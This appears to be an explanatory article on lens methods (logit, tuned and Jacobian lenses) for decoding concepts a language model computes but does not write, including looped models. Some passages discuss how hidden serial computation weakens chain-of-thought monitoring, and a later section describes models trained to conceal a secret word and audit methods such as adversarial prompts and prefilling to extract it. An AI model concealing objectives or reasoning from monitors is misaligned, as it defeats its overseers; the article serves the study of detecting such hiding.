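# Reading what a language model computes but does not say: logit-lens probes of silent concepts across repeated passes

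## What can a language model compute without saying it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Before each fragment, it does a long calculation on lists of numbers, and only the final result becomes text. Researchers can also turn the intermediate numbers into words, which sometimes differ from the ones the model writes.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a small example. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The copied text did not mention fruit. But when the researchers took the numbers from the model's middle layers partway through "crookedly" and converted them into a ranked list of words, "orange" ranked first.

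Anyone who reads that list learns something about the model that isn't in the text, but it is less clear how much. The word might be a step in the model's work, or it might just echo the instruction and have no effect on anything later. Some newer models also run the same layers several times before each word, which produces a series of lists that may differ. What can we conclude from these lists, and does the answer change when the layers repeat?

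### From text to numbers and back

Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "Crookedly" is split into several tokens, including "ook" and "edly". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the *hidden state*. It usually has several thousand entries, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gemma 3 4B, the small open model used in the article's experiments, has 34 layers.

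Each layer does two things, and both times it adds its result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. (Hence the other common name, the residual stream.) One of the two is a small network that works on each position separately. The other is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write it as

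$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)XW_V$$

The rows of $X$ are the hidden states at all positions, $d$ is a fixed size that keeps the scores in a reasonable range, and training has set the three matrices $W$. The product inside the brackets scores each position against every other, and a model that writes from left to right blocks out the later ones. The softmax then turns a row of scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to one:

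$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Attention uses these weights to give each position an average of what the earlier positions hold. The instruction about citrus fruits comes many tokens before "ook" and can reach the hidden state there only through attention.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and moves on to the next position.

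This last step reduces several thousand numbers to one token, discarding nearly all the information they hold. At the first layer, the hidden state holds little more than the identity of the current token, and at the last layer it holds the prediction of the next one. In the layers between, it can also hold other information.

### What repeats in a repeated pass

A model's "repeated passes" can refer to any of three things, and a changing word list means something different in each case.

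In a single forward pass, the run from the input to one prediction, the hidden state goes through a series of layers, each with its own weights. The model can compute a fair amount along the way. *Verbalizable Representations* reports the word lists read from successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5 when it was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 a little later, and 49, the model's answer, only in the final layers.

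The model also repeats its computation along the text. After choosing a token, it runs the same layers, with the same weights, at the next position. Each of these repetitions adds a token to the text, and later positions can attend to what earlier ones computed.

A looped model applies one block of layers repeatedly at the same position, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Each pass is called a *loop*. The model uses the same weights in every loop, just as it does at every position, but it doesn't output any tokens between loops.

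Running an ordinary model twice on the same prompt produces the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The model's layers contain no random step; chance enters only when the program draws a token from the probabilities. Finding "orange" in the hidden states of ten such runs therefore counts as one observation.

### How much fits between two words

An ordinary language model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works out the limit. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. A result computed at layer 30 can therefore reach layer 5 at the next position only through the written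 token. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, and there are more steps than the layers can carry out, the calculation has to pass through the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between two readable points, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Work that can run in parallel does not add to the depth. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because each step can add the remaining numbers in pairs, which halves how many are left. The depth is at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps for the 1B model.

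These figures are upper limits set by the architecture, and they don't measure how much of that capacity a model uses. The evidence on use suggests that it has grown more slowly than written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out any reasoning. That length has doubled about half as fast as the length an earlier group measured for software tasks with written reasoning, though the ratio is rough because the task sets differ. Redwood Research attributes the gap to progress since GPT-4 having come mostly from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass.

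### Two looped models

Looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, lets a language model compute more without writing it out. Interpretability researchers study the looped models Huginn and Ouro most, and the two differ in ways that affect how their internal computations can be read.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), built Huginn because squeezing all internal work down to one token at a time looked wasteful to them. The model has three parts: opening layers $P$, a shared block $R$ that does the looping, and closing layers $C$. For an input text $x$ and $r$ loops it computes

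$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The opening layers turn the text into vectors $e$. The looped state $s_0$ starts as random noise. At every loop, the block joins the current state with $e$ and maps the result back to the ordinary width before applying its layers. Supplying the input again at each loop is called input injection. After the last loop, the closing layers turn the state into token probabilities $p$. The model has two opening layers, four in the block and two closing ones, so with 32 loops its eight layers run for a total of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer steps. The number of loops varied at random during training, which is why a user can choose it afterwards.

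Huginn is an exception to the rule about re-running because it starts from random numbers, so its hidden states can differ between two runs on the same prompt. Geiping and colleagues chose the random start and the input injection to push the loops towards an end state that does not depend on the starting numbers, but whether a given state gets there has to be measured.

Ouro is simpler. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeat the whole stack of layers $\mathcal M^L$ and put nothing before it except the token vectors, and nothing after it except the unembedding:

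$$F^{(t)}=\mathrm{lmhead}\circ\underbrace{\mathcal M^L\circ\cdots\circ\mathcal M^L}_{t\ \text{loops}}\circ\mathrm{emb}$$

The two published sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, loop four times. They have no random start and, as Blayney and colleagues note in comparing the two designs, no input injection, so from the second loop on the layers receive only the hidden state. After each loop, a small gate estimates whether the model should stop.

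The difference at the exit matters most for reading the hidden state. Ouro's training scored the model's next-token prediction after every loop, so the unembedding can decode the state at the end of each one. Huginn passes the looped state through two closing layers before the unembedding, so applying the unembedding directly to a state from the middle of the loops means using it on a format it never receives when the model runs normally.

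The loops do real work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn solved none with a single loop and between 35 and 42 per cent with 32, depending on how the scoring matched answers. A model cut off after one loop is an easy opponent, of course. The fairer comparison is with a twin of the same size and without loops, which Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data. After 180 billion tokens each, the twin solved about 2 per cent of the problems and the looped model about 10. The looped model also did far more arithmetic per token, but that is the point: it did the extra arithmetic before each word, where no reader of the text could follow it. (In these tests both models could write out their steps too, so the loops added to written reasoning and did not replace it.)

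In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb for judging how much harder looping makes oversight. A looped model's silent depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Looping therefore need not add silent depth, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But the number of loops is easy to raise. Depth in ordinary open models has grown slowly for years, and they estimate that doubling it through loops would equal years of that growth. Their measure deliberately treats any chain of thought that descends from training on human text as readable, even if later training has garbled it, so it can understate how much computation is hidden.

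The issue may already extend beyond research models. Some press reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September 2026, uses looped layers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and that the cause is unclear. More depth would fit the public evidence, but nobody outside the company can check this yet.

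Looping does make successive readings easier to compare, because the model reuses the same layer on each pass. In an ordinary model, each layer has its own weights, so a change in the word list from one layer to the next may reflect a change of format as much as a change of content.

### Decoded, used, reportable, said

The statement that the model "was thinking of oranges" in the painting case combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

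A concept is *decodable* if some method can recover it from the hidden state. The word list alone shows only that "orange" is decodable at "ook". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses a scoreboard as a comparison, since it tracks a game without affecting it.

The model *uses* a concept if changing the concept changes what the model does next, so testing for use requires an intervention. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the word lists of the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6.

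A concept can be decoded from a model during a task that does not depend on it, and a model can use information that does not appear in the decoded words. *Verbalizable Representations* has an example of each. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and could decode "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing that decoded concept with "French" changed the model's answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. When given text set to a fixed line width, the model broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the decoded word lists until the researchers asked for the count.

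A concept is *reportable* if the model would name it when asked. To test this, the researchers added the pattern for "lightning" to the hidden states across a user's message and told the model that someone might have planted a thought. The model named lightning only when the conversation called for a report. In a control, the researchers planted nothing but filled in the opening of the reply so that it claimed a detection. The model's most likely word was then "elephant". Nobody had planted that concept, but it was not pure invention, since "elephant" also ranked high in the word lists for the prompt.

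Finally, the model *says* a concept if the token appears in its text. The token is chosen using only the final prediction. In the painting case, the word lists switch in the last few layers from fruit to "edly", the rest of "crookedly", and "orange" never gets near the output. Chance also matters when the program samples from the predicted probabilities. A token with a probability of 9 per cent appears about once in eleven draws, although the hidden state is the same for every draw.

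## How does a lens turn a hidden state into the probability of a concept?

The word lists in the painting and spider examples came from a *lens*, a calculation that uses the hidden state at one layer to score every token in the vocabulary. Researchers mainly use three lenses, which can return different words for the same hidden state. Researchers also use several methods to turn these scores into a measure of how strongly one concept is present, and these methods can also give different results.

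### Decoding a layer as if it were the last

The oldest of the three is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The hidden state has the same number of entries at every layer (1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, the model in the post), so a researcher can apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a state from the middle:

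$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The normalisation rescales it to a standard size, so doubling every number in $h_\ell$ doesn't change the reading. To get each token's logit, the lens multiplies the rescaled state entry by entry with that token's row $u_t$ of $W_U$ and adds up the results. This inner product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The softmax then turns the logits into the probabilities the model would predict if all the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

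The post applies the lens to a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind and then better guesses, which the last layers refined. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and then the correct "oregressive".

The method assumes that a direction in the hidden state represents the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its hidden states by an arbitrary amount at each layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would return gibberish. The assumption is still plausible because layers only add to the hidden state, which tends to keep directions in place, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

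How well the assumption holds depends on the model. It holds well in GPT-2. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens was unreliable on two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A forum discussion, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, describes the same failure: GPT-Neo's hidden states stay in coordinates of their own until the last layer. (For looped models with closing layers, such as Huginn, there is also a *coda lens*, which runs the state through those layers first.)

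Even on GPT-2, a lens shows only what is at the position it reads. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the text contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked very low until the last few layers. But at its first appearance, "plasma" had stayed unusually visible through the layers. Attention probably copied it from there in the last few layers. So a low reading at one position doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

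### Two ways to correct the coordinates

The *tuned lens* keeps the final steps of the logit lens and puts a learned map in front of them, a different one for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate or stretch the hidden state, and the vector $b_\ell$ shifts it. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution $q$ close to the model's final distribution $p$. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

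$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. According to the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, the trained lens shows the best prediction that can be made from the state at that layer. That is useful for finding out how early a model's answer becomes predictable. It is less useful for silent content, because the training gives the lens no credit for showing a concept that the model never outputs.

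The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations*. To build it, the researchers measured how the final hidden states respond to small changes. If they nudge one number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, every number in the final hidden state may change a little, both at that position and at later ones. The table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

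$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

A made-up model with only two numbers in its hidden state shows what the correction does. Suppose the middle layers store "spider" in the first number, but the unembedding looks for it in the second, so that $u_{\text{spider}}=(0,1)$. For the state $h=(3,0)$, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. Suppose also that raising the first number by 1 in the middle of the model raises the second number at the end by 0.8 on average. Leaving out the normalisation, we get

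$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_{\text{spider}}\cdot Jh=2.4$$

The J-lens now detects "spider", but averaging can also hide the concept. If the later layers raised the second number by 0.8 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 0.8 in the other half, the average change would be 0, and the J-lens would miss "spider" as the logit lens does.

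Both corrections replace the remaining layers with a simple map, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, offers an explanation for why they behave differently. A map fitted to the output captures what the later layers usually compute from a concept, so for a state that contains "basketball", it gives whatever usually follows from basketball. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to a change to the state that is too small to trigger any new computation in those layers, so it stays closer to what the state currently contains.

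The review also attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions in the average. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has probably already retrieved "basketball", but the next word is "plays". A lens limited to the next token is therefore unlikely to show "basketball" there. But Anthropic's researchers found that even a J-lens limited to the current position gave more readable lists in the earlier layers.

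Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass (the calculation that produces derivatives) for every number in the hidden state, repeated for each text sample. Few samples are needed. In Anthropic's tests, a J-lens fitted on ten samples recovered more unspoken concepts than the other two lenses. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

### Where the lenses disagree

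*Verbalizable Representations* compares the three lenses layer by layer, giving depth as a percentage of the whole model. In the first third, no two lenses agree on the top token, and none gives meaningful words. Between about 38 and 58 per cent, the J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts while the logit lens mostly does not. From about 62 per cent on, the logit lens shows them too. In the last few layers, all three show the model's next token.

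One test prompt leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below 58 per cent depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. Anyone using the tuned lens alone could easily miss the step that led to the answer. This is the main reason Anthropic's researchers prefer even the uncorrected logit lens to the tuned lens for studying silent content.

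They also found that the tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the other lenses do at early layers, but nearly all of this advantage comes from the fixed shift $b_\ell$. The matrix $A_\ell$ hardly changes anything at these depths. Since the shift is the same for every input, it cannot reflect anything about a particular text.

The tuned lens agrees best with the model's own next-token predictions at every depth. The J-lens agrees least, falling below even the logit lens through most of the network. Anthropic's researchers regard this as a feature, because they did not build the J-lens to anticipate the output. That is fair, but it means we can't use this agreement to decide which lens is better at reading unspoken concepts.

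The same kind of difference appears in a much smaller model. *J-Space* gives Gemma 3 4B the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and reads the hidden state at the end of the text. The logit lens first shows possible next words, such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. The J-lens already shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24.

### Scoring one concept

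The two lenses gave different tokens for the same animal. To follow the concept through the layers, a researcher would have to decide which tokens count as the concept and what to measure.

Probability is the obvious measure, but it depends on the scores of all the other tokens too. Suppose a concept has a logit of 5 in two hidden states. In the first, its only rival also has a logit of 5, so the concept's probability is 50 per cent. In the second, the rival has a logit of 9, and the concept's probability is

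$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^9}=\frac{1}{1+e^4}\approx 1.8\%$$

The concept's own score is the same in both states, so its probability can fall simply because another token's score rises. This is a constant problem in late layers, where the next token takes over the top of the list, as "edly" replaced "orange" in the painting example.

Using the logit itself doesn't fully solve this. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a higher logit may only reflect a general rise. These made-up cases show how the measures come apart:

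| Concept's logit | Other tokens | Concept's probability | Concept's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | one at 5 | 50% | joint first |
| 5 | one at 9 | 1.8% | second |
| 9 | one at 13 | 1.8% | second |
| 5 | 50,256 at 0 | 0.3% | first |

The last case has as many tokens as GPT-2's vocabulary. The concept scores well above every other token, but the other tokens together have nearly all the probability.

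Rank handles both problems better. A general rise does not affect it, and a single strong rival lowers the concept by only one place. But rank ignores margins, and some token always comes first, even when the lens can't decode the state at all, so it helps to check the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to the layers of Llama-2 and found an entropy of about 14 bits in the first half of the model. A completely even spread over its 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits, so the top token in those layers means very little.

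A researcher can also compare the hidden state with one word's direction and leave the rest of the vocabulary out. For the J-lens, the direction $v_t$ of token $t$ is the matching row of $W_UJ_\ell$. The score is either the inner product $\langle v_t,h_\ell\rangle$ or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(v_t,h_\ell)=\frac{\langle v_t,h_\ell\rangle}{\|v_t\|\,\|h_\ell\|}$$

In the two-number example, where $v_{\text{spider}}=(0.8,1)$, the inner product is 2.4 and the cosine is about 0.62. Doubling the hidden state would double the inner product but leave the cosine unchanged. Anthropic's researchers use this kind of score to test whether a concept is present above some threshold, but neither number has a natural threshold. A cosine of 0.62 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the cosines for the same word on texts unrelated to spiders.

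Related words cause trouble here as well. The directions for "spider" and "spiders" probably lie close together, so a state that contains one will also score high on the other. *Sparse decomposition* reduces this overlap by rebuilding the hidden state from only a few word directions:

$$h_\ell\approx\sum_{t\in S}a_t\,v_t,\qquad a_t\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

Anthropic's researchers usually set $k$ to no more than 25. The states that such a sum can match exactly make up the J-space. Once "spiders" is in the sum, adding "spider" improves the match very little, so "spider" may get a weight of zero. The resulting list has fewer near-duplicates, but a concept can be present even when a word for it has a weight of zero.

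Several tokens can express the same concept, because a word can appear with or without a capital letter or a leading space, in the plural, or in another language. Only one token can come next, so the concept's probability is the sum of their probabilities. If four spellings of a word have 10 per cent each and an unrelated word has 15, the unrelated word ranks first although the concept has 40 per cent in total. Wendler and colleagues therefore accounted for alternative spellings and leading spaces.

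Words that need several tokens are harder to score, because a lens scores only one token at a time and other words may start with the same fragment. All the Chinese words tested were single tokens, but only 13 per cent of the Russian ones were. Each synonym added to the list increases the total probability, even on unrelated texts. Researchers should therefore fix the list before looking at the readings and measure a baseline on texts where the concept plays no part.

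### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner, working independently, tried the J-lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and found it worse than the logit lens. The implementation passed two checks. Setting $J$ to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the running network to within one part in a million.

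The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its typical rank for the right token was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. The second test looked at the tokens one to five places further on, where a lens that averages over later positions should do well. At layer 9, the J-lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at every distance, so it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

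The first result is less damaging than it looks, since Anthropic's researchers had reported the same weakness in their own comparison, but the second is harder to dismiss. Too little data is probably not the cause, because the experimenter saw almost no change after going from 30 text samples to 150, and ten had been enough for Anthropic. The choice of token positions mattered more. The first few tokens of a text often have unusually large hidden states, which can distort the average, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* skipped the first four when fitting its own lens. On GPT-2, skipping the first 32 improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

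Which lens did better depended on model size in *JLence*, a one-person reproduction on open models that compared how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. With 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B), the logit lens equalled or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. With 7 billion, the J-lens was ahead in those layers, matching in 10.7 per cent of cases at layer 19 against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. The gap was much wider on a single prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 7-billion model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11 and 61 in layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it between 50,000 and 120,000 in the middle of the network.

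The trend with model size isn't simple, though. On this measure, the J-lens comes last in Anthropic's far larger model. The evidence from GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, is mixed. The J-lens lost at 22 of 23 layers in the first test and trailed by about 5 to 7 nats in the second, with the gap growing at greater distances. The experimenter says the gap widens with scale, but at every distance it was smaller in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small.

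The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family. If GPT-2's layers already share coordinates, a correction has little to fix and can still add errors. The replication is good evidence that the J-lens is not the better decoder for every model. It is weaker evidence about silent content, because neither test checked for a concept that the model had left unsaid.

### Common words start ahead

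The same experimenter found a problem that affects both lenses. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector, which the unembedding turns into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. It therefore tends to favour common tokens over rare ones, whatever the hidden state.

At the first layer tested, removing the bias worsened the right token's typical rank from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. Much of what had looked like early prediction of the next token was a bias toward common tokens. The J-lens still ranked the right token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, so the bias does not explain the failed replication.

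It does explain a result that at first looked like a success. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in $J$, the J-lens performed better at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and they were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The lens had become better at guessing frequent tokens, but its output carried no information about the prompt.

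The figure of 0.656 is specific to GPT-2, since newer models often use a normalisation without a fixed vector. But in any model where some tokens have a built-in advantage, it is safer to compare a word's score with the same word's score on other texts than with the scores of different words.

### Does "flower" mean that the model is using English?

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts such as a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank. The model correctly filled the blank with "花", but in the middle layers the logit lens gave a higher probability to "flower", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English was the most probable language from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese was the most probable in the last ten.

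Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no language, and the English word happens to be closest to it. Another possibility is that the model translates into English, works on the problem there and translates the result at the end. This is plausible because English made up about 90 per cent of its training text.

Another two-number example shows how this could work. Suppose the first number represents the concept of a flower and the second represents language, and the unembedding's vectors are $(0.9,-0.4)$ for "flower" and $(0.6,0.8)$ for "花". A hidden state of $(10,0)$ then contains the concept but nothing about language. Its inner products are 9 with "flower" and 6 with "花", so if these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 95 per cent. The lens can only assign probabilities to tokens, and the English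 token's vector is closer to this hidden state.

To support their explanation, Wendler and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lies in directions that matter to the unembedding, on a scale where a typical token's own vector would score 100 per cent. The state scored about 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to 30 as Chinese became dominant. The middle layers therefore hold a lot of information that the logit lens cannot show, which could include a concept not tied to any language. The low score does not prove this, because it would also fit a model that uses English words and stores other information alongside them. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would have mapped any English in the middle layers to the Chinese output.

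The J-lens hasn't settled the dispute. It also tends to show English words for prompts in other languages, and *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* tentatively accepts that Claude represents concepts in English by default. But the review also suggests that vector length may explain part of the effect. If English tokens have longer vectors in the unembedding, their scores will be more extreme in both directions, so they will reach the top of a list more often than equally relevant words in other languages.

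## Do the probes find concepts that are known to be present but unsaid?

Nobody knows what Llama-2's middle layers hold when the logit lens shows "flower", so we can't use that case to judge how good the lens is. A better test uses hidden content that the experimenter has chosen. Researchers have done this by training models to keep a secret, telling them what to think about, and adding concepts directly to their hidden states.

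### A word the model must not say

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the prompts or training conversations, not even as a player's correct guess, so the copy had to learn it from the hints it was trained to give.

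For the "smile" model, the logit lens gave the secret word a high probability around layers 30 to 37. The peaks often fell on tokens such as "a" or "the", and the word was much weaker elsewhere. Cywiński and colleagues therefore averaged over the whole reply. If $p_{32,t}(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at layer 32 and position $t$, its score over a reply of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{32,t}(w)$$

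In a 50-token reply, a word with a probability of 60 per cent at two positions and zero elsewhere averages 2.4 per cent, which is higher than a filler word with 2 per cent at every position. The researchers then removed every token the model had written, since the secret could not be among them, and took the top one or top five remaining tokens as guesses.

They compared the logit lens with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state into a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, tends to respond to one theme. The SAE for layer 32 had about 16,000 latents, and the guesses came from the latents most active on average over the reply. Several other methods used only the model's text.

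| Method | Models whose secret it found at least once in ten attempts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts written by another model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Opening the reply with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| The same opening after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
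| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Direct questioning never found the secret. The logit lens found it in 15 of the 20 models, but with five guesses on each of ten replies, it could name up to 50 candidates. With one guess per reply, the lens was right 16.5 per cent of the time, while Gemma 3 12B, given only the hints, was right 54.5 per cent of the time.

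So the secret can be found without looking inside these models. Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, because reading the hints is unlikely to work on a model that actively conceals an objective. That is reasonable, but it also limits what we can conclude from the lens's success. The Taboo models have to keep the word active during the reply because they are giving hints about it, and a model with a hidden objective may not have to keep that objective active.

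The choice of layer 32 is another weakness. Cywiński and colleagues picked it because the secret word often appeared there. An inspector who doesn't know the secret can't pick a layer that way. A later study of secret-keeping models, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tuned its methods on a separate validation set. It also gave the auditor, a smaller language model, only one guess at the Taboo word.

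*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to ruling out the hints as the source of the reading. It groups the layer-32 hidden states of each of 21 Taboo models into regions, using 500 game transcripts per model. The states come only from two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, which never contain the secret. The method then runs the same transcripts through the original Gemma and keeps only the regions that contain states from the Taboo model and none from the original. This should remove anything the original model also derives from the hints.

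In 17 of the 21 models, at least one remaining region had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and in 12 it was the closest. An inspector would still have to pick the right region and have a copy of the model from before it learned the secret.

All the words in Cywiński and colleagues' study are single tokens, which suits a lens because each entry it shows is a single token. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tested longer words, using 126 prompts whose answers depend on an unspoken word of one to four tokens. The J-lens found single-token words well but did much worse as the words got longer. For "photosynthesis", for example, the best it could show was "phot".

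Their remedy is a *template lens*. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a word and stop just before it. The average hidden state at the end of those passages, corrected for what all words have in common, becomes that word's direction. The template lens found long and short words about equally well. However, it can only find words on a prepared list (about 12,700 common ones in this test), and it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

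### Thinking about aquariums

The Taboo models needed special training, but an ordinary model can hold a word on request. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the word's presence with a *concept vector* instead of a lens. To make one, he recorded the hidden state $h(w)$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average for a set $B$ of 100 other words:

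$$c_w=h(w)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{b\in B}h(b)$$

He then measured how closely the hidden states lined up with $c_w$ while the model wrote the sentence. A concept vector doesn't use the unembedding, so it avoids the logit lens's problem with coordinates. But it can only be used to test for a concept the researcher already has in mind.

All the models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. They represented it less strongly when told not to, though most still stayed above baseline. The word's representation faded to baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models, where it may still have influenced the output.

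Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the instruction. Lindsey also compared sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", but the gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. So a positive or negative phrase near the word isn't enough to produce the full effect.

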